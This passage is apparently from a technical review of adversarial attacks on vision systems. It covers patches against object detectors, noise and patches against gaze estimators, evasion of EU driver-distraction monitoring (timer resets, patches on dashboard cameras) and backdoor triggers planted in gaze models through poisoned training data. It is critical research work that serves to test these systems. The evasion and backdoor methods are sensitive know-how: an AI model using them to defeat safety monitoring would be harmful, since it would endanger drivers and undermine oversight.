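The patterns were sensitive to small changes of viewpoint. The camera had two lenses side by side, and the team also reported the higher of the confidence scores from the two lenses. By that measure, the detector's confidence was 0.59 for the car and 0.53 for the cup. Taking the higher score always raises the result somewhat, but such large increases suggest that a pattern can fail when the viewpoint shifts slightly to one side.

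In 81 further runs with the model car, the team varied the projector, room light, distance and angle. The detector's confidence fell by a median of 0.65% at 0.5 m, 16% at 1 m and 77% at 1.5 m. These figures do not show that a pattern grows stronger with distance. The team apparently optimised a new pattern in each run, so the runs did not test whether one pattern still works when conditions change. The detector also missed the car beyond 1.5 m even without a pattern, so it was probably already close to failing at 1.5 m.

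In outdoor tests, Biton and colleagues used a projector to hide a parked car completely and to lower confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39. They report no trial with plain projected light, which might also have lowered the scores. They say the method can't be used on moving objects because the projector can't follow them in real time.

### Cars filmed from above

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, describe tests at much longer distances, with three cars filmed from a building at about 40 m and from a drone at about 60 m, in sun and shade. One patch was a sheet of about 119 by 84 cm on the car's roof, and the other was a set of 3.2 m strips on the ground around it. The attack was white-box, against a version of YOLOv3 trained on overhead images.

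The strips worked better in the digital tests, lowering the detector's objectness score by 86%, compared with 73% for the roof patch. In the physical tests, the roof patch worked better. Those results are given as the average score with a patch divided by the average without one, so a lower ratio means a stronger attack. From the building, the ratio was between 0.20 and 0.34 for the roof patch and between 0.43 and 0.75 for the strips. The caption of the table with these results cites another publication, so some or all of the measurements may come from earlier work.

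This is the only one of the five studies with moving targets. From the building, the roof patch scored 0.34 and 0.29 on moving cars and 0.20 to 0.29 on stationary ones, so movement weakened its effect only slightly. The patch's size helps to explain this, because a car at 20 km/h moves 11 cm during a 1/50 s exposure, about 9% of the sheet's length, while the walker described earlier moves 17.5% of the width of his face.

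The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Woo and Lee find that adding simulated rain, fog and other weather to the optimisation does not help, because it reduced the patches' effect on objectness scores. But in their table, patches trained with weather lowered mean AP further than those trained without it in all six comparisons, so an operator who cares about missed cars would draw the opposite conclusion.

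### Controls and rates without an attack

A patch covers part of its target, so some of its effect may come from the covering rather than the pattern. The last column below estimates that share for the two studies that tested random patterns digitally. It divides the drop in AP from a random pattern by the drop from an optimised one.

| Target and detector | AP, no patch | AP, random | AP, optimised | Share of drop from random pattern |
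|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, YOLOv2 | 100% | 92% | 22% | 10% |
| Person, DETR | 100% | 78% | 49% | 44% |
| Car from above, strips | 56% | 27% | 7% | 59% |
| Car from above, roof patch | 56% | 20% | 6% | 72% |

The random patch had little effect on YOLOv2, but on DETR, a newer type of detector, it accounted for nearly half of the loss. For the roof patch, the figure was almost three quarters. Woo and Lee attribute the loss mainly to the optimised patterns, which their objectness scores support but their AP figures do not. Tests of every detector therefore need a blank or random patch of the same size as a control, preferably in the physical test too.

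The experimenter also needs the detection rate without an attack at every distance. Yuan and Zhang subtract the failure rate without a patch from the rate with one and call the difference attack gain. This removes failures that would have happened anyway, but it also limits the gain at long range. If a detector finds 90% of people near the camera and 20% far away, and a patch lowers these rates to 45% and 10%, the gain falls from 45 points to 10, although the patch prevents half of the detections at both distances. If a paper reports the detection rates with and without the patch, readers can calculate both the gain and the share of detections prevented.

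### Three thousand frames from three people

A long video can make a small experiment look precise. In an invented example, three people wear the same patch while a camera records 1,000 frames of each. The patch hides Anna in 950 frames, Ben in 900 and Carl in 550, which is 80% of the 3,000 frames. If the frames were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 78.6% to 81.4%.

That interval says almost nothing about the next person to wear the patch. If the experimenter instead treats the three people as the sample, with rates of 95%, 90% and 55%, the interval runs from about 26% to the maximum of 100%. It is so wide because frames of one person resemble each other. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size:

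effective frames = n / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

where n is the total number of frames, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between frames of the same person. In this example ρ is about 0.3, so the 3,000 frames are worth about ten independent ones. Filming each person for twice as long leaves the number at ten, but filming six people instead of three doubles it.

The experimenter still has to count passes as well, because neither interval shows whether Anna's 50 failures came in one walk or in many.

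Real studies also have far more frames than targets. The aerial tests contain 7,351 frames, which is just under five minutes of video at 25 frames per second, but they show only three cars. The roughly 2,100 photographs that Yuan and Zhang used to check their model show seven objects, and the cardboard rig has six figures. Having so few targets limits how far the results apply to others, however many images the researchers take.

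### The camera and the walker

A test report should state the camera, lens, image size and exposure time, and whether the exposure was automatic. Without these details, the overexposed patch in *Breaking the Illusion* would look like evidence that patches fail in bright light. Shortening the exposure from 1/50 s to 1/500 s also cuts a walker's motion blur to a tenth, so the same patch could fail at one setting and work at the other.

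None of the five studies measured a patch on a walking person. A cardboard figure on a trolley would add motion blur, but not folding cloth, swinging arms or a turning body. The experimenter needs real walkers to test those effects, and each walker should make several passes with the patch, then repeat them with a control patch. The corridor test of printed face masks came closest, but it didn't report distances, although marks on the floor could have provided them.

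## Digital attacks on gaze estimation

A gaze estimator outputs a direction, whereas a face recogniser outputs a name and a person detector outputs boxes. An attack can shift that direction by a little or a lot. Robots, cars and headsets use gaze estimates to infer what a person is attending to. Researchers have shown that changes to an image file can push the estimate far from the truth, often to a direction of the attacker's choice. Doing the same in front of a camera is harder, because the eyes are small, move by millimetres and must stay uncovered for the person to see.

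### Two angles instead of a name

A gaze estimator starts as a face recogniser does, by finding the face and its landmarks and cropping the image. Many estimators also normalise the crop, which means redrawing it as if a camera had faced the head from a fixed distance without tilt. Depending on the design, the network receives the whole face, the eyes or both. It returns two angles, pitch θ for up and down and yaw φ for left and right, which together give a direction in space:

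g = (cos θ · sin φ, sin θ, cos θ · cos φ)

With both angles at zero, g is (0, 0, 1), a look straight into the camera. The angular error between two directions g and h is

error = arccos((g · h) / (|g| |h|))

Gaze error is calculated from the same cosine that face recognisers compute, but with no stored face or threshold. The error means little unless the paper states which direction it was measured from. A successful attack produces a large error from the true direction or, if the attacker chose a target direction, a small error from that target.

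Even without an attack, gaze estimates can be far from the true direction. In *Gaze4HRI*, Sezer, Küçük and colleagues (2026) tested five published networks on 52 people who looked at marks on a table or followed a camera on a robot arm. The networks took face crops of 224 or 448 pixels a side and were not tuned for this setting. In the lighting test, their average errors ranged from about 10 to 20 degrees. Dimming the lamp to a tenth of full strength raised one network's average error from 14 to 19 degrees, and every network failed when people looked steeply downwards. An attack that shifted the estimate by 5 degrees would be hard to notice among errors of this size.

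### Noise and four target directions

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, describe their attack as the first on such networks. It was digital and white-box, and it looked for the altered image x̃ that solves

minimise error(G(x̃), t), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where G is the gaze estimator and t the direction the attacker wants. The program took many small steps, much like projected gradient descent, and kept the best image it found. With the largest limit and the smallest step, it took 1,024 steps.

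The four target gaze directions combined a pitch of 45 degrees up or down with a yaw of 45 degrees left or right, which put each one 60 degrees away from looking into the camera. Three of the networks were trained mostly on photographs of people at laptops. According to Sezer and colleagues, these people's gaze stayed within about 20 degrees of the camera in pitch and yaw, so the targets were far outside the range in most of those networks' training data.

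The table gives the average error relative to the target, so a small number means a successful attack. Noise is measured in brightness levels out of 255. The 4-level column covers one part of each photograph collection, usually one person, and the 64-level column covers everyone.

| Network | Input | Noise up to 4 levels | Noise up to 64 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | Whole face | 1.3° | 0.6° |
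| Gaze-Net | One eye | 49.2° | 0.6° |
| RT-GENE | Both eyes | 14.6° | 1.8° |
| RT-GENE, more varied training images | Both eyes | 16.3° | 3.2° |
| CA-Net | Face and both eyes | 41.5° | 36.5° |

Full-Face needed noise of only 4 levels. Most people can't see a change that small, but it is also far smaller than the errors that printing and scanning added in the eyeglass tests.

On a second photograph collection, CA-Net's gaze estimate ended 37.4 degrees from the target, close to the 36.5 degrees in the table. Xu and colleagues rank CA-Net as the most robust of the four networks, but when the noise was limited to 4 levels, Gaze-Net's estimate ended farther from the target. The ranking therefore depends on how much noise the attacker may use.

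### Whether CA-Net resisted the attack

CA-Net makes a coarse estimate from the face and then refines it using the face and eyes together. Xu and colleagues attacked each type of input independently, and they do not say whether the face and eye crops changed at the same time. If the attack altered only the face or only the eye crops, the clean input would have pulled the estimate back toward its original value. Someone who alters the original photograph changes all the crops together, because the software cuts them from the same picture. The loss also summed the errors of the coarse and final estimates, so the search was partly optimizing an output that the user never sees.

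The results also suggest that the search was imperfect. On one person's photographs, raising the noise limit from 4 to 64 levels brought CA-Net only about 4 degrees closer to the target, although 64 levels is enough to redraw much of an eye. In a test on Full-Face with noise of up to 32 levels, altering the whole face left an error of 1.4 degrees, while altering only the eyes left 0.3 degrees. A perfect search would do at least as well with the whole face, because it could leave everything except the eyes unchanged, but this search changed every pixel at every step, whether or not that helped.

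CA-Net may still have some real resistance. Its estimates for a given target all ended at a similar distance from that target, which could mean that the network's output cannot move very far or that the search got stuck in the same place each time. Telling these apart would require altering the original photograph, letting the noise reach all the crops and restarting the search from many random points.

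The attack made CA-Net's gaze estimates wrong even though they missed the target by 37 degrees. Xu and colleagues do not report this network's error to the true direction, but it can be estimated from their other results. After the attack, Full-Face's output lay almost exactly on the targets, and its error to the true direction was 60.7 degrees. The targets were therefore about 61 degrees from where that person was really looking. CA-Net, attacked on the same person's photographs, ended about 38 degrees from the targets, so its estimates must have been wrong by at least 23 degrees on average. That would be enough for an attacker who only wants to hide where he is looking.

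### Training against the noise

The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data. Xu and colleagues trained their networks to produce similar outputs for a photograph and its attacked version. They left out CA-Net because it had already performed well. The table shows errors relative to the true gaze direction, and its last two columns are for noise of up to 64 levels.

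| Network | No attack, before | No attack, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Face | 2.5° | 2.7° | 60.7° | 57.5° |
| Gaze-Net | 4.6° | 3.9° | 58.9° | 40.6° |
| RT-GENE | 10.2° | 14.2° | 60.0° | 57.0° |
| RT-GENE, more varied training images | 10.9° | 15.5° | 60.0° | 35.5° |

Xu and colleagues call the defence effective, but this overstates the result for Full-Face and the first version of RT-GENE, which improved by about 3 degrees. The second version of RT-GENE improved most, but its ordinary error rose by nearly half. The same network did better against noise of up to 16 levels, where the defence cut its error under attack from 57.7 to 24.5 degrees.

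Feng's bachelor's thesis, *Adversarial Attack and Training on Deep Learning-based Gaze estimation* (2023), reports a much larger benefit from adversarial training. Feng trained a small network on 14 people and tested it on a fifteenth. Noise of up to 5 levels raised the error in gaze direction from 8.8 to 78.7 degrees. After 20 rounds of training on attacked images only, the error was 10.8 degrees under attack and still 8.8 degrees without it.

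The two results are compatible because Feng allowed only much fainter noise and tested the network with the same attack and settings used to produce its training images. The defence also increased error more on a larger network, where error on ordinary images roughly doubled from 6.8 to 13.9 degrees. Small differences in the thesis deserve little weight, because one control run had an error of 9.8 degrees instead of 8.8 even though it used no noise or search steps and should have left the images unaltered.

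Feng also found that the attack grew weaker once the limit rose above about 31 levels. Ten steps of 0.6 levels can move a pixel by at most 6 levels, so with a high limit the final image consists mostly of the random noise from which the search started. An operator who tested a network this way might conclude that it resists attack when the search was just too weak.

All this training prepared networks for faint noise spread over the image. Neither study tested a defended network against a printed patch, which completely changes one region and leaves most of the image unchanged.

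### The part of the face a wearer cannot cover

Xu and colleagues restricted the noise to one region of the face at a time to find out which regions matter. They attacked Full-Face with noise of up to 32 levels.

| Region with noise | Error to the target |
|---|---|
| Eyes | 0.28° |
| Nose | 30.3° |
| Mouth | 26.6° |
| Nose and mouth | 4.4° |
| Rest of the face | 1.0° |

Noise is most effective over the eyes, but a wearer cannot cover them with an opaque print. The print would block the wearer's view and hide the iris, so an estimator might fail because it had no visible eye to measure, rather than because of the pattern. Glasses frames and make-up can carry a pattern only around the eyes.

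The attacks in the other rows worked better. Noise on the nose and mouth together, the area a face mask covers, brought the estimate within 4.4 degrees of the target. Noise on the rest of the face brought it even closer, presumably because that area is large. But the attack computed this noise separately for each photograph and controlled the change to every pixel exactly. A printed mask has the same pattern in every frame, and the camera blurs it.

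If the targets again lay about 61 degrees from the true gaze, noise on the nose alone made the estimate wrong by at least 30 degrees. Such noise may therefore be enough to make the estimate inaccurate, though it works poorly for steering it to a chosen direction.

### A patch that nobody printed

Xu and colleagues also designed a patch for Full-Face, a circle with the same position and pattern in every photograph. They kept it off the facial landmarks so that software could still find the face. The circle filled about 3.6% of the crop. If a face 16 cm wide filled the crop, the circle would be 3.4 cm across. They optimised the patch on a tenth of one person's photographs and tested it on all of them.

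| Weight of the smoothness penalty | Error to the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1° |
| 1,000 | 18.0° |
| 5,000 | 38.4° |

The smoothing penalty was total variation, which the eyeglass attacks used to make patterns that survive printing. Smoothing barely changed the gaze direction estimated under attack when the noise covered the whole face, but the patch lost most of its accuracy, probably because a small area allows few other ways to produce the same effect. Without the penalty, the patch may depend on sharp detail that a printer or a distant camera would lose.

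The test has no control patch. A plain circle on the same spot might also have shifted the estimate, so it is unknown how much of the shift the pattern caused. The photographs for the optimisation and the test came from the same person, so it is also unknown whether the patch would work on anyone else.

Xu and colleagues wrote that it would be easy to print the patch, stick it on a face and photograph the result. They did not try this, and they doubted it would work well because they had trained on one collection of photographs and printed colours differ from screen colours. Searches up to October 2026 found no study in which a live person wore a printed pattern optimised against a gaze estimator.

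The closest physical work targeted face or iris recognition rather than gaze estimation. Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames surrounded the eyes but attacked face recognition, as did the adversarial eye shadow described in Wei and colleagues' survey. *Outsmarting Biometric Imposters* (2024) attacked iris recognition by showing iris images on an electronic-paper display in front of a near-infrared camera. Nobody wore the display, and iris recognition depends on the texture of the iris, whereas gaze estimation depends on its position in the eye. Worn accessories have caused wrong gaze estimates, but only in networks that someone had tampered with during training.

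### How far the iris moves

Suppose the iris sits roughly 12 mm in front of the eye's centre of rotation. A turn of 10 degrees then moves the iris sideways by 12 mm times the sine of 10 degrees, or about 2 mm. The table gives this movement in pixels for the idealised camera described earlier, with a person facing it. The last column gives the turn that moves the iris by one pixel.

| Distance | Width of the iris | Shift from a 10° turn | Turn that shifts it one pixel |
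|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 23 pixels | 4.0 pixels | 2.5° |
| 1.4 m | 8.2 pixels | 1.4 pixels | 7° |
| 5 m | 2.3 pixels | 0.4 pixels | 26° |
| 10 m | 1.2 pixels | 0.2 pixels | 60° |

A network can detect iris movements smaller than one pixel because they slightly change the brightness of pixels at the edge of the iris. But at 5 m the white of the eye on either side of the iris is only about two pixels wide, so noise and compression can easily hide such a change.

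A lens with ten times the focal length restores the four pixels at 5 m, but it does not recover the detail lost to motion. Someone walking across the view is blurred over 28 mm, about 13 times the distance the iris moves when the eye turns 10 degrees, so a camera needs a much shorter exposure to read the gaze of passers-by.

The patch loses detail over the same distances. It covers about 66 pixels at 0.5 m and 7 at 5 m, where the camera would record little more than a blur.

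### Gaze inferred from the head

For a distant camera, the head is a better clue to gaze direction than the iris. The tip of the nose is roughly 10 cm in front of the axis about which the head turns, so a 10-degree turn moves it about 17 mm. At 5 m that is 3.3 pixels, eight times the shift of the iris.

Gaze estimators use information about the head even at close range, partly because the eyes alone can mislead. *Learning to Detect Head Movement in Unconstrained Remote Gaze Estimation* (2020) notes that a person's eyes can look different to the camera when the head moves, even if the gaze direction stays the same. Its method therefore gives the network the head's orientation as well as the image, and infers that orientation from the shape of the eyes if it was not recorded.

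Some systems estimate gaze from the head alone. The *Proceedings of eNTERFACE 2015 Workshop on Intelligent Interfaces* (2018) describe an installation that used the position and angle of a visitor's head to work out which part of a screen the visitor was looking at. They quote Murphy-Chutorian, who wrote that head pose gives a coarse indication of gaze when the eyes are not visible. Head pose suited this installation because the screen was about as wide as its distance from the visitor. Looking from the centre to the edge therefore required a gaze shift of about 27 degrees, which most people make partly by turning the head.

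Training data can also force a network to learn to estimate gaze without seeing the eyes. Gaze360, on which three of the five networks in *Gaze4HRI* were trained, includes people looking up to 140 degrees away from the camera. At such angles the camera usually sees the side or back of the head and no eyes. For estimating gaze from a distance, *EyeTAG* (2026) cites a 2022 method by Nonaka, Nobuhara and Nishino that uses the coordination of the eyes, head and body over time.

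As distance increases, gaze estimation gradually relies less on the eyes and more on the head, at a rate that depends on the lens. With the idealised camera, the eyes still contribute at 1.4 m, but at 5 m the estimate probably depends mostly on the head. An attack designed for that distance would have to make the head appear to face another way. Changing the broad regions that a mask or face paint covers seems more promising than changing anything close to the eyes, though nobody seems to have tried it.

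The wearer could also turn his head. If he faces 30 degrees to the left of the camera and turns his eyes 30 degrees to the right, he is looking straight at the camera, but an estimator that follows the head would put his gaze 30 degrees to the left. This error is about as large as the one produced by noise on the nose, and it requires no pattern. Sezer and colleagues included such conflicts between head and gaze in their tests. Only one of their networks, PureGaze trained on a dataset with very varied head poses, handled every condition except steeply downward gaze. A future test of a worn pattern at long range should include people who turn their heads this way without wearing a pattern.

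### When software classifies eye movements

Some software infers what a person is doing from a series of gaze estimates. Hagestedt, Backes and Bulling (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Classifiers for Eye-based User Modelling*, attacked such a classifier. Their data came from 20 people who read a comic, a newspaper and a textbook in a virtual-reality headset that recorded their eyes 30 times a second. Software divided the recordings into fixations (when the eye rests on a point), saccades (when it jumps to the next one) and blinks. It then summarised each 45-second stretch in 54 numbers, such as average fixation length, pupil size and the frequency of certain saccade sequences. A support vector machine, which separates groups by a boundary, identified the type of document from these numbers.

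The attack moved the 54 numbers towards the boundary in small steps until the classifier gave a wrong answer or the change reached a limit. In most cases accuracy fell well below one third, the rate expected from guessing. The hardest task was making newspaper reading look like textbook reading, where accuracy fell from 80–90% to about 40%. The attack transferred only partly to a different kind of classifier, a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The altered data reduced its accuracy, but seldom below the guessing rate.

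Hagestedt and colleagues describe most of the changes as small because they were smaller than the average distance between two unaltered samples. This standard is loose because two unaltered samples can come from different people reading different documents, so a change could greatly alter one reader's data and still count as small.

The team then retrained the classifier with attacked samples included in the training data. Accuracy on normal data hardly changed, and under untargeted attack it stayed between 40 and 70%. Some targeted attacks still pushed accuracy below chance, though at least one, from newspaper to comic, now needed changes larger than the natural distance between samples.

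The attack altered numbers inside the software. It is unclear whether a person could produce the same numbers by moving their eyes, because many of the numbers depend on one another. Longer fixations, for example, leave time for fewer saccades in 45 seconds. The realistic threat is a program on the headset's computer that can change the data between the eye tracker and the classifier.

Someone in front of an ordinary camera could affect such a classifier only through the gaze estimator. A worn pattern that shifted every estimate by the same 20 degrees would change what the person seemed to be looking at, but not the length of the fixations or the direction of the saccades, so the classifier would probably still recognise reading. A pattern that held the estimate on one target would remove the saccades, and the software would record one very long fixation, which does not look like reading.

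## Driver-attention cameras and gaze models with hidden triggers

Gaze estimation is now a legal requirement in new cars in the EU. According to Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks European legislation, EU rules have required new models of car, van, lorry and bus to warn distracted drivers since 7 July 2024, and all new vehicles to do so since 7 July 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records that a UN body adopted a regulation based on the EU rule in March 2026, by 35 votes to none.

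In some ways a driver is an easier target for an attacker than a passer-by. At 70 cm, the idealised camera described earlier records the driver's face about 220 pixels wide, and the driver hardly moves across its view. Distance and motion blur therefore protect a car's camera much less than one in a station hall. The attacker's obstacles are the steps between the face and the warning. A typical system lights the face with near-infrared lamps and estimates where the head points, how far the eyelids are open and which part of the cabin the driver is looking at. It gives a warning only after a set time.

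### Near-infrared light and things worn on the face

The EU rule requires the system to work by day and by night. An ordinary camera records little in a dark cabin, and visible lamps would dazzle the driver, so the system uses near-infrared light. Its camera records brightness but no colour, and under a single lamp the brightness of a surface depends on how much light it reflects at the lamp's wavelength.

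Near-infrared imaging can erase a printed pattern. Suppose, with invented figures, that one ink reflects 60% of visible light and its neighbour 20%, but they reflect 70% and 65% of near infrared. The first looks three times as bright to a person but only 8% brighter to the camera. This loss of contrast is inferred from how inks reflect light, not measured in a car. Cohen and Sharif avoided it by limiting the pattern on their printed eyeglasses to shades that the camera could distinguish, and the glasses fooled near-infrared face recognisers. An attacker who can test prints under a lamp similar to the car's should be able to do the same. The car's lamp may also help the attacker, because it makes the face look more alike by day and by night.

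There is better evidence on eyewear and masks. For *What Do You See in Vehicle?*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues photographed 125 people with a driver-monitoring system's infrared camera, mounted behind the steering wheel. The subjects looked at numbered stickers around the cabin and said each number aloud to confirm where they were looking. The 44,705 images include daylight and garage scenes, and some show reflections in glasses. The table gives the average angular error in gaze direction, with no attack, for two of the networks. Full-Face is the design that Xu and colleagues fooled with the faintest noise, and GazeDPTR is Cheng and Zhu's team's own design.

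| Worn by the driver | Full-Face | GazeDPTR |
|---|---|---|
| No glasses | 12.40° | 6.63° |
| Glasses | 14.43° | 6.77° |
| No mask | 13.35° | 6.57° |
| Mask | 15.20° | 7.44° |
| Sunglasses | 21.39° | 16.41° |

Clear glasses barely affected the better network, so reflections are probably a problem only in images where they cover the iris. The study does not report those images separately. A mask added less than a degree of error, so if a printed mask had a large effect, almost all of it would come from the pattern. Sunglasses more than doubled the error without any optimisation. Only a few subjects wore them, but the increase appeared in all eight networks tested. Tests of adversarial eyeglass frames on a driver camera therefore need a control run with ordinary dark glasses.

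Dark glasses are not a reliable way to deceive the system, however. The reported error of 16 degrees has no stated direction, so the estimated gaze will sometimes land on the road and sometimes on the driver's lap. A system may also detect that the eyes are hidden. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) require a failure signal when something blocks the sensor for more than a short time, but at minimum this only has to cover a sensor that measures no light at all. If the system finds too few facial features, the manufacturer may either warn the driver on the display or describe the limitation in writing, for instance in the manual, so covering the eyes may trigger a message in some cars but not in others.

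### From head pose to a gaze zone

An attacker could disturb the facial landmarks used in normalisation, the step in which many gaze estimators redraw the face from a standard viewpoint. The resulting error in head angle would rotate the image that the gaze network receives. Nobody appears to have tested this attack in a car, but Cheng and colleagues found that normalisation is fragile there even without an attack. The usual method, which keeps the head upright in the redrawn image, raised one network's error from 7.44 to 8.53 degrees because its estimate of the head's axes became unstable at extreme angles. A version that used only the direction from the camera to the face lowered the error to 7.04 degrees. This version probably also gives an attacker fewer ways to interfere, since it ignores the tilt of the head.

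Eyelid opening is used mainly to detect sleepiness, which the EU covers in a separate rule, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021). Measuring it could still complicate an attack on gaze. The upper eyelid drops when a person looks down, so a driver reading a phone in his lap has partly closed eyes. If a pattern made the gaze network report that he was looking straight ahead, the eyelid measurement might suggest that he was falling asleep, which could set off a sleepiness warning. This is also an inference, and it depends on the system measuring eyelids separately from gaze.

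The system then has to map the gaze direction to a place. The EU rule counts everything more than 30 degrees below the driver's eye level as a distracting area, except the windows, a 10-degree margin around them, and certain areas far to the side. To hide a distraction, an attacker has to move the estimated gaze to any point outside this area. If a driver looks 45 degrees down at a phone, an upward shift of 15 degrees might be enough. An object 60 degrees down would require a shift of 30 degrees.

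This task is harder than making the estimate inaccurate, because shifting it further downwards achieves nothing, but easier than steering it in one specific direction. Xu and colleagues' digital attacks produced shifts of this size, but they controlled the images' pixels exactly. A smaller shift may also be enough if the driver looks near the edge of the area. Cheng and colleagues' best classifier, which divides the cabin into regions such as mirrors and windscreen, reached an average precision of 81.8% without any attack. Confusion between neighbouring regions is therefore common, and an experimenter has to subtract these errors before concluding that a pattern hid anything.

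### A clock that a short error may reset

When a driver keeps looking into the distracting area, the EU rule requires the car to warn them within 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or more, and within 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The manufacturer may add 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions that it has declared in advance, such as features of the driver or surroundings that affect the system.

A time limit protects against brief attacks that aim to cause false warnings. To make an attentive driver seem distracted, a pattern has to hold the gaze estimate in the wrong area for 3.5 seconds. Hiding a real distraction can take much less time. If the estimate briefly leaves the distracting area, the system may treat this as the driver looking up and restart its count.

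The rule addresses this by forbidding the timer to reset because of an image-processing fault or a brief glance out of the area and back. But the manufacturer decides how long an interruption to tolerate, and the minimum is only 50 milliseconds. Suppose a system makes ten estimates per second and a pattern makes each one wrong with a probability of one half, independently of the others. With the minimum tolerance, a single wrong estimate lasts long enough to permit a reset, which is almost certain to happen within 3.5 seconds. If the system tolerates gaps of half a second, a reset requires six wrong estimates in a row, which has about a 22% chance of happening in the same period. Real errors come in runs, which would raise that 22%. A system that added up the time spent looking down, instead of restarting the timer, would resist the pattern in both cases.

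A driver's distraction is easy to hide when the timer that tracks it resets quickly, but hiding a road sign is difficult because the car stores the signs it has detected.

### What the EU test asks of a driver

To approve a vehicle, testers have at least one driver look at a series of points, such as the driver's knees, the passenger's footwell, the gear shifter and the infotainment screen. They test each point at one speed between 20 and 35 km/h and another between 50 and 65 km/h, by day and by night unless daylight does not affect the system. The road and its light may be real or simulated. The driver keeps looking at the point until the system gives a warning or the warning is at least three seconds overdue. The system must respond within 4 seconds at the higher speed and 6.5 seconds at the lower one, including half a second allowed for measurement uncertainty.

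The test driver wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows, unless the manufacturer chooses to allow any of these. A car can therefore pass the driving test without monitoring anyone in sunglasses. The manufacturer must separately submit evidence from repeated trials with a representative group of drivers, and a list of the system's limitations and their effects. That evidence may cover eyewear and masks, but outsiders cannot assume it does.

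The test also tolerates occasional misses. If the system misses a glance, the testers repeat that point up to twice, and the system fails only if it misses both repeats. The rule lists 14 kinds of place to look at, so a vehicle that has them all gets 28 checks across the two speeds. A system that missed one glance in five would have about an 80% chance of passing all 28, if the misses were independent. Three misses at the same point are much more likely if the cause is constant, as a worn pattern would be, but the test doesn't include drivers wearing such patterns.

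The procedure does not test deliberate deception. Test drivers must act as people naturally would when looking at each point. The closest provision requires protection of the failure signal against simple unauthorised modification, which concerns the car's electronics rather than the camera's images. Euro NCAP, the consumer programme that awards safety stars to new cars, has its own driver-monitoring protocols. These are separate from legal approval, so their test conditions cannot be inferred from the EU's use of a bare-faced test driver.

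The absence of deception tests makes sense for a warning meant to help the driver. The rule requires manufacturers to let drivers manually switch off the warnings or the whole system until they next start the car, so a driver who finds the warnings annoying doesn't need an optimised pattern to avoid them. Deception matters more when someone else relies on the monitoring, such as an employer who checks on lorry drivers, or when a car steers itself only while the driver watches the road.

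### A patch on the dashboard camera

*BB-Patch* (Kumar, Gupta and Buduru, 2024) proposed an attack for a driver who wants to use his phone undetected. He would stick a printed patch to a spot on the dashboard camera, and the software would classify him as driving safely. The attack is black-box, meaning it works without access to the model's internals. A program makes small random changes to the patch and uses the resulting changes in the model's loss to estimate how to adjust it. This requires a score from the model after every change. Cars do not normally display these scores, so a driver would have to develop the patch on another model and rely on it transferring to the one in the car.

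The target was a classifier that sorted pictures into safe and unsafe driving, rather than a gaze estimator. Its data were colour images of 44 drivers, taken from the side by a camera above the front passenger seat. Such a model can use cues like a phone, a cup or a hand off the wheel. The table gives the classifier's accuracy for five network designs. The white-box patch comes from an earlier method with access to each network's internals.

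| Network | No patch | White-box patch | BB-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.6% | 65.7% | 51.2% |
| XceptionNet | 96.0% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| MobileNet | 96.8% | 66.0% | 62.8% |
| VGG16 | 98.1% | 60.5% | 75.3% |
| ConvNet | 97.3% | 89.5% | 82.1% |

Accuracy is the wrong measure for this attack because it can be the same whether a patch makes the model always answer "safe" or guess at random. If half the pictures show safe driving, accuracy is 50% in both cases. But always answering "safe" hides every distraction, while random guessing would still produce warnings for half the distracted drivers, along with false warnings for attentive ones. Kumar and colleagues show one distracted driver whom the model classified as safe, but they do not report what share of distracted drivers it misclassified this way. They also report no control with a plain patch of the same size.

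Their evidence of transfer comes from general photographs rather than drivers. Three of the six accuracy figures for transferred patches match, to two decimal places, the figure for the network on which the team trained the patch. Separate networks would rarely produce such exact matches, so some numbers may have been copied by mistake.

*BB-Patch* describes its patch as physical, but all its results come from patches that software added to stored images, not from prints placed on a camera. A camera focused on a driver cannot also focus on paper touching its lens, so a small opaque spot there slightly dims the whole picture and leaves no sharp pattern in it. The simulation instead pasted the patch into the image in full detail. A translucent patch designed for a blurred view might still work, as in the test on a Tesla's camera mentioned earlier, but it would need a different optimisation.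 *BB-Patch* therefore shows that some distraction classifiers are vulnerable to edited images, but it does not show what a sticker on a camera would do.

### A trigger planted during training

Backdoor attacks have fooled gaze estimators in tests with a real camera, but the attacker had already tampered with the model. Developers often train on public photographs that nobody has verified, hire others to train a model, or download a finished one. Du, Jia and Liu (2025), in *SecureGaze*, consider an attacker who exploits this. He adds a trigger, such as a coloured square, to some of the training images and changes their labels to one gaze direction he chooses, or he trains the model himself and gives it to the victim. The model then works normally unless the trigger appears, in which case it outputs the chosen direction.

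An attacker who uses an adversarial example has to find a weakness in a model that has not been tampered with, and the pattern may stop working when it is printed or seen from a distance. With a backdoor, the attacker first picks an object, then makes the model learn to respond to it. The object can be large, plain and easy for a camera to record, so most of the physical limits on optimised patterns no longer apply. But the threat comes from whoever supplies the data or the model, because someone sitting in front of a camera cannot plant a backdoor in it.

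For their physical test, Du and colleagues used white tape on the face as the trigger. They made the training data by drawing white squares onto faces from a large collection of phone photographs, rather than photographing real tape. They labelled those images as looking straight ahead, at zero degrees in both pitch and yaw. Four people then sat at a desk and followed a red square as it appeared for two seconds in each corner of a 24-inch monitor, while a webcam recorded them at 25 frames per second. The table gives the average angle between the estimated gaze and the attacker's target, so a small angle means the backdoor worked.

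| Person | No tape | Tape | Tape, after the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.1° | 1.71° | 15.9° |
| 2 | 18.9° | 1.07° | 16.6° |
| 3 | 11.2° | 0.98° | 10.3° |
| 4 | 9.77° | 1.17° | 7.6° |

The tape worked on all four people, with no overlap between the two conditions. No trial used tape on an untampered model, but it is hard to see how plain tape could bring every estimate within two degrees of the same point without a backdoor. Testing four people at one desk is enough to show that a simple object can trigger a backdoor in the physical world, but not how often it would fail among many drivers, in changing light or with the tape partly hidden.

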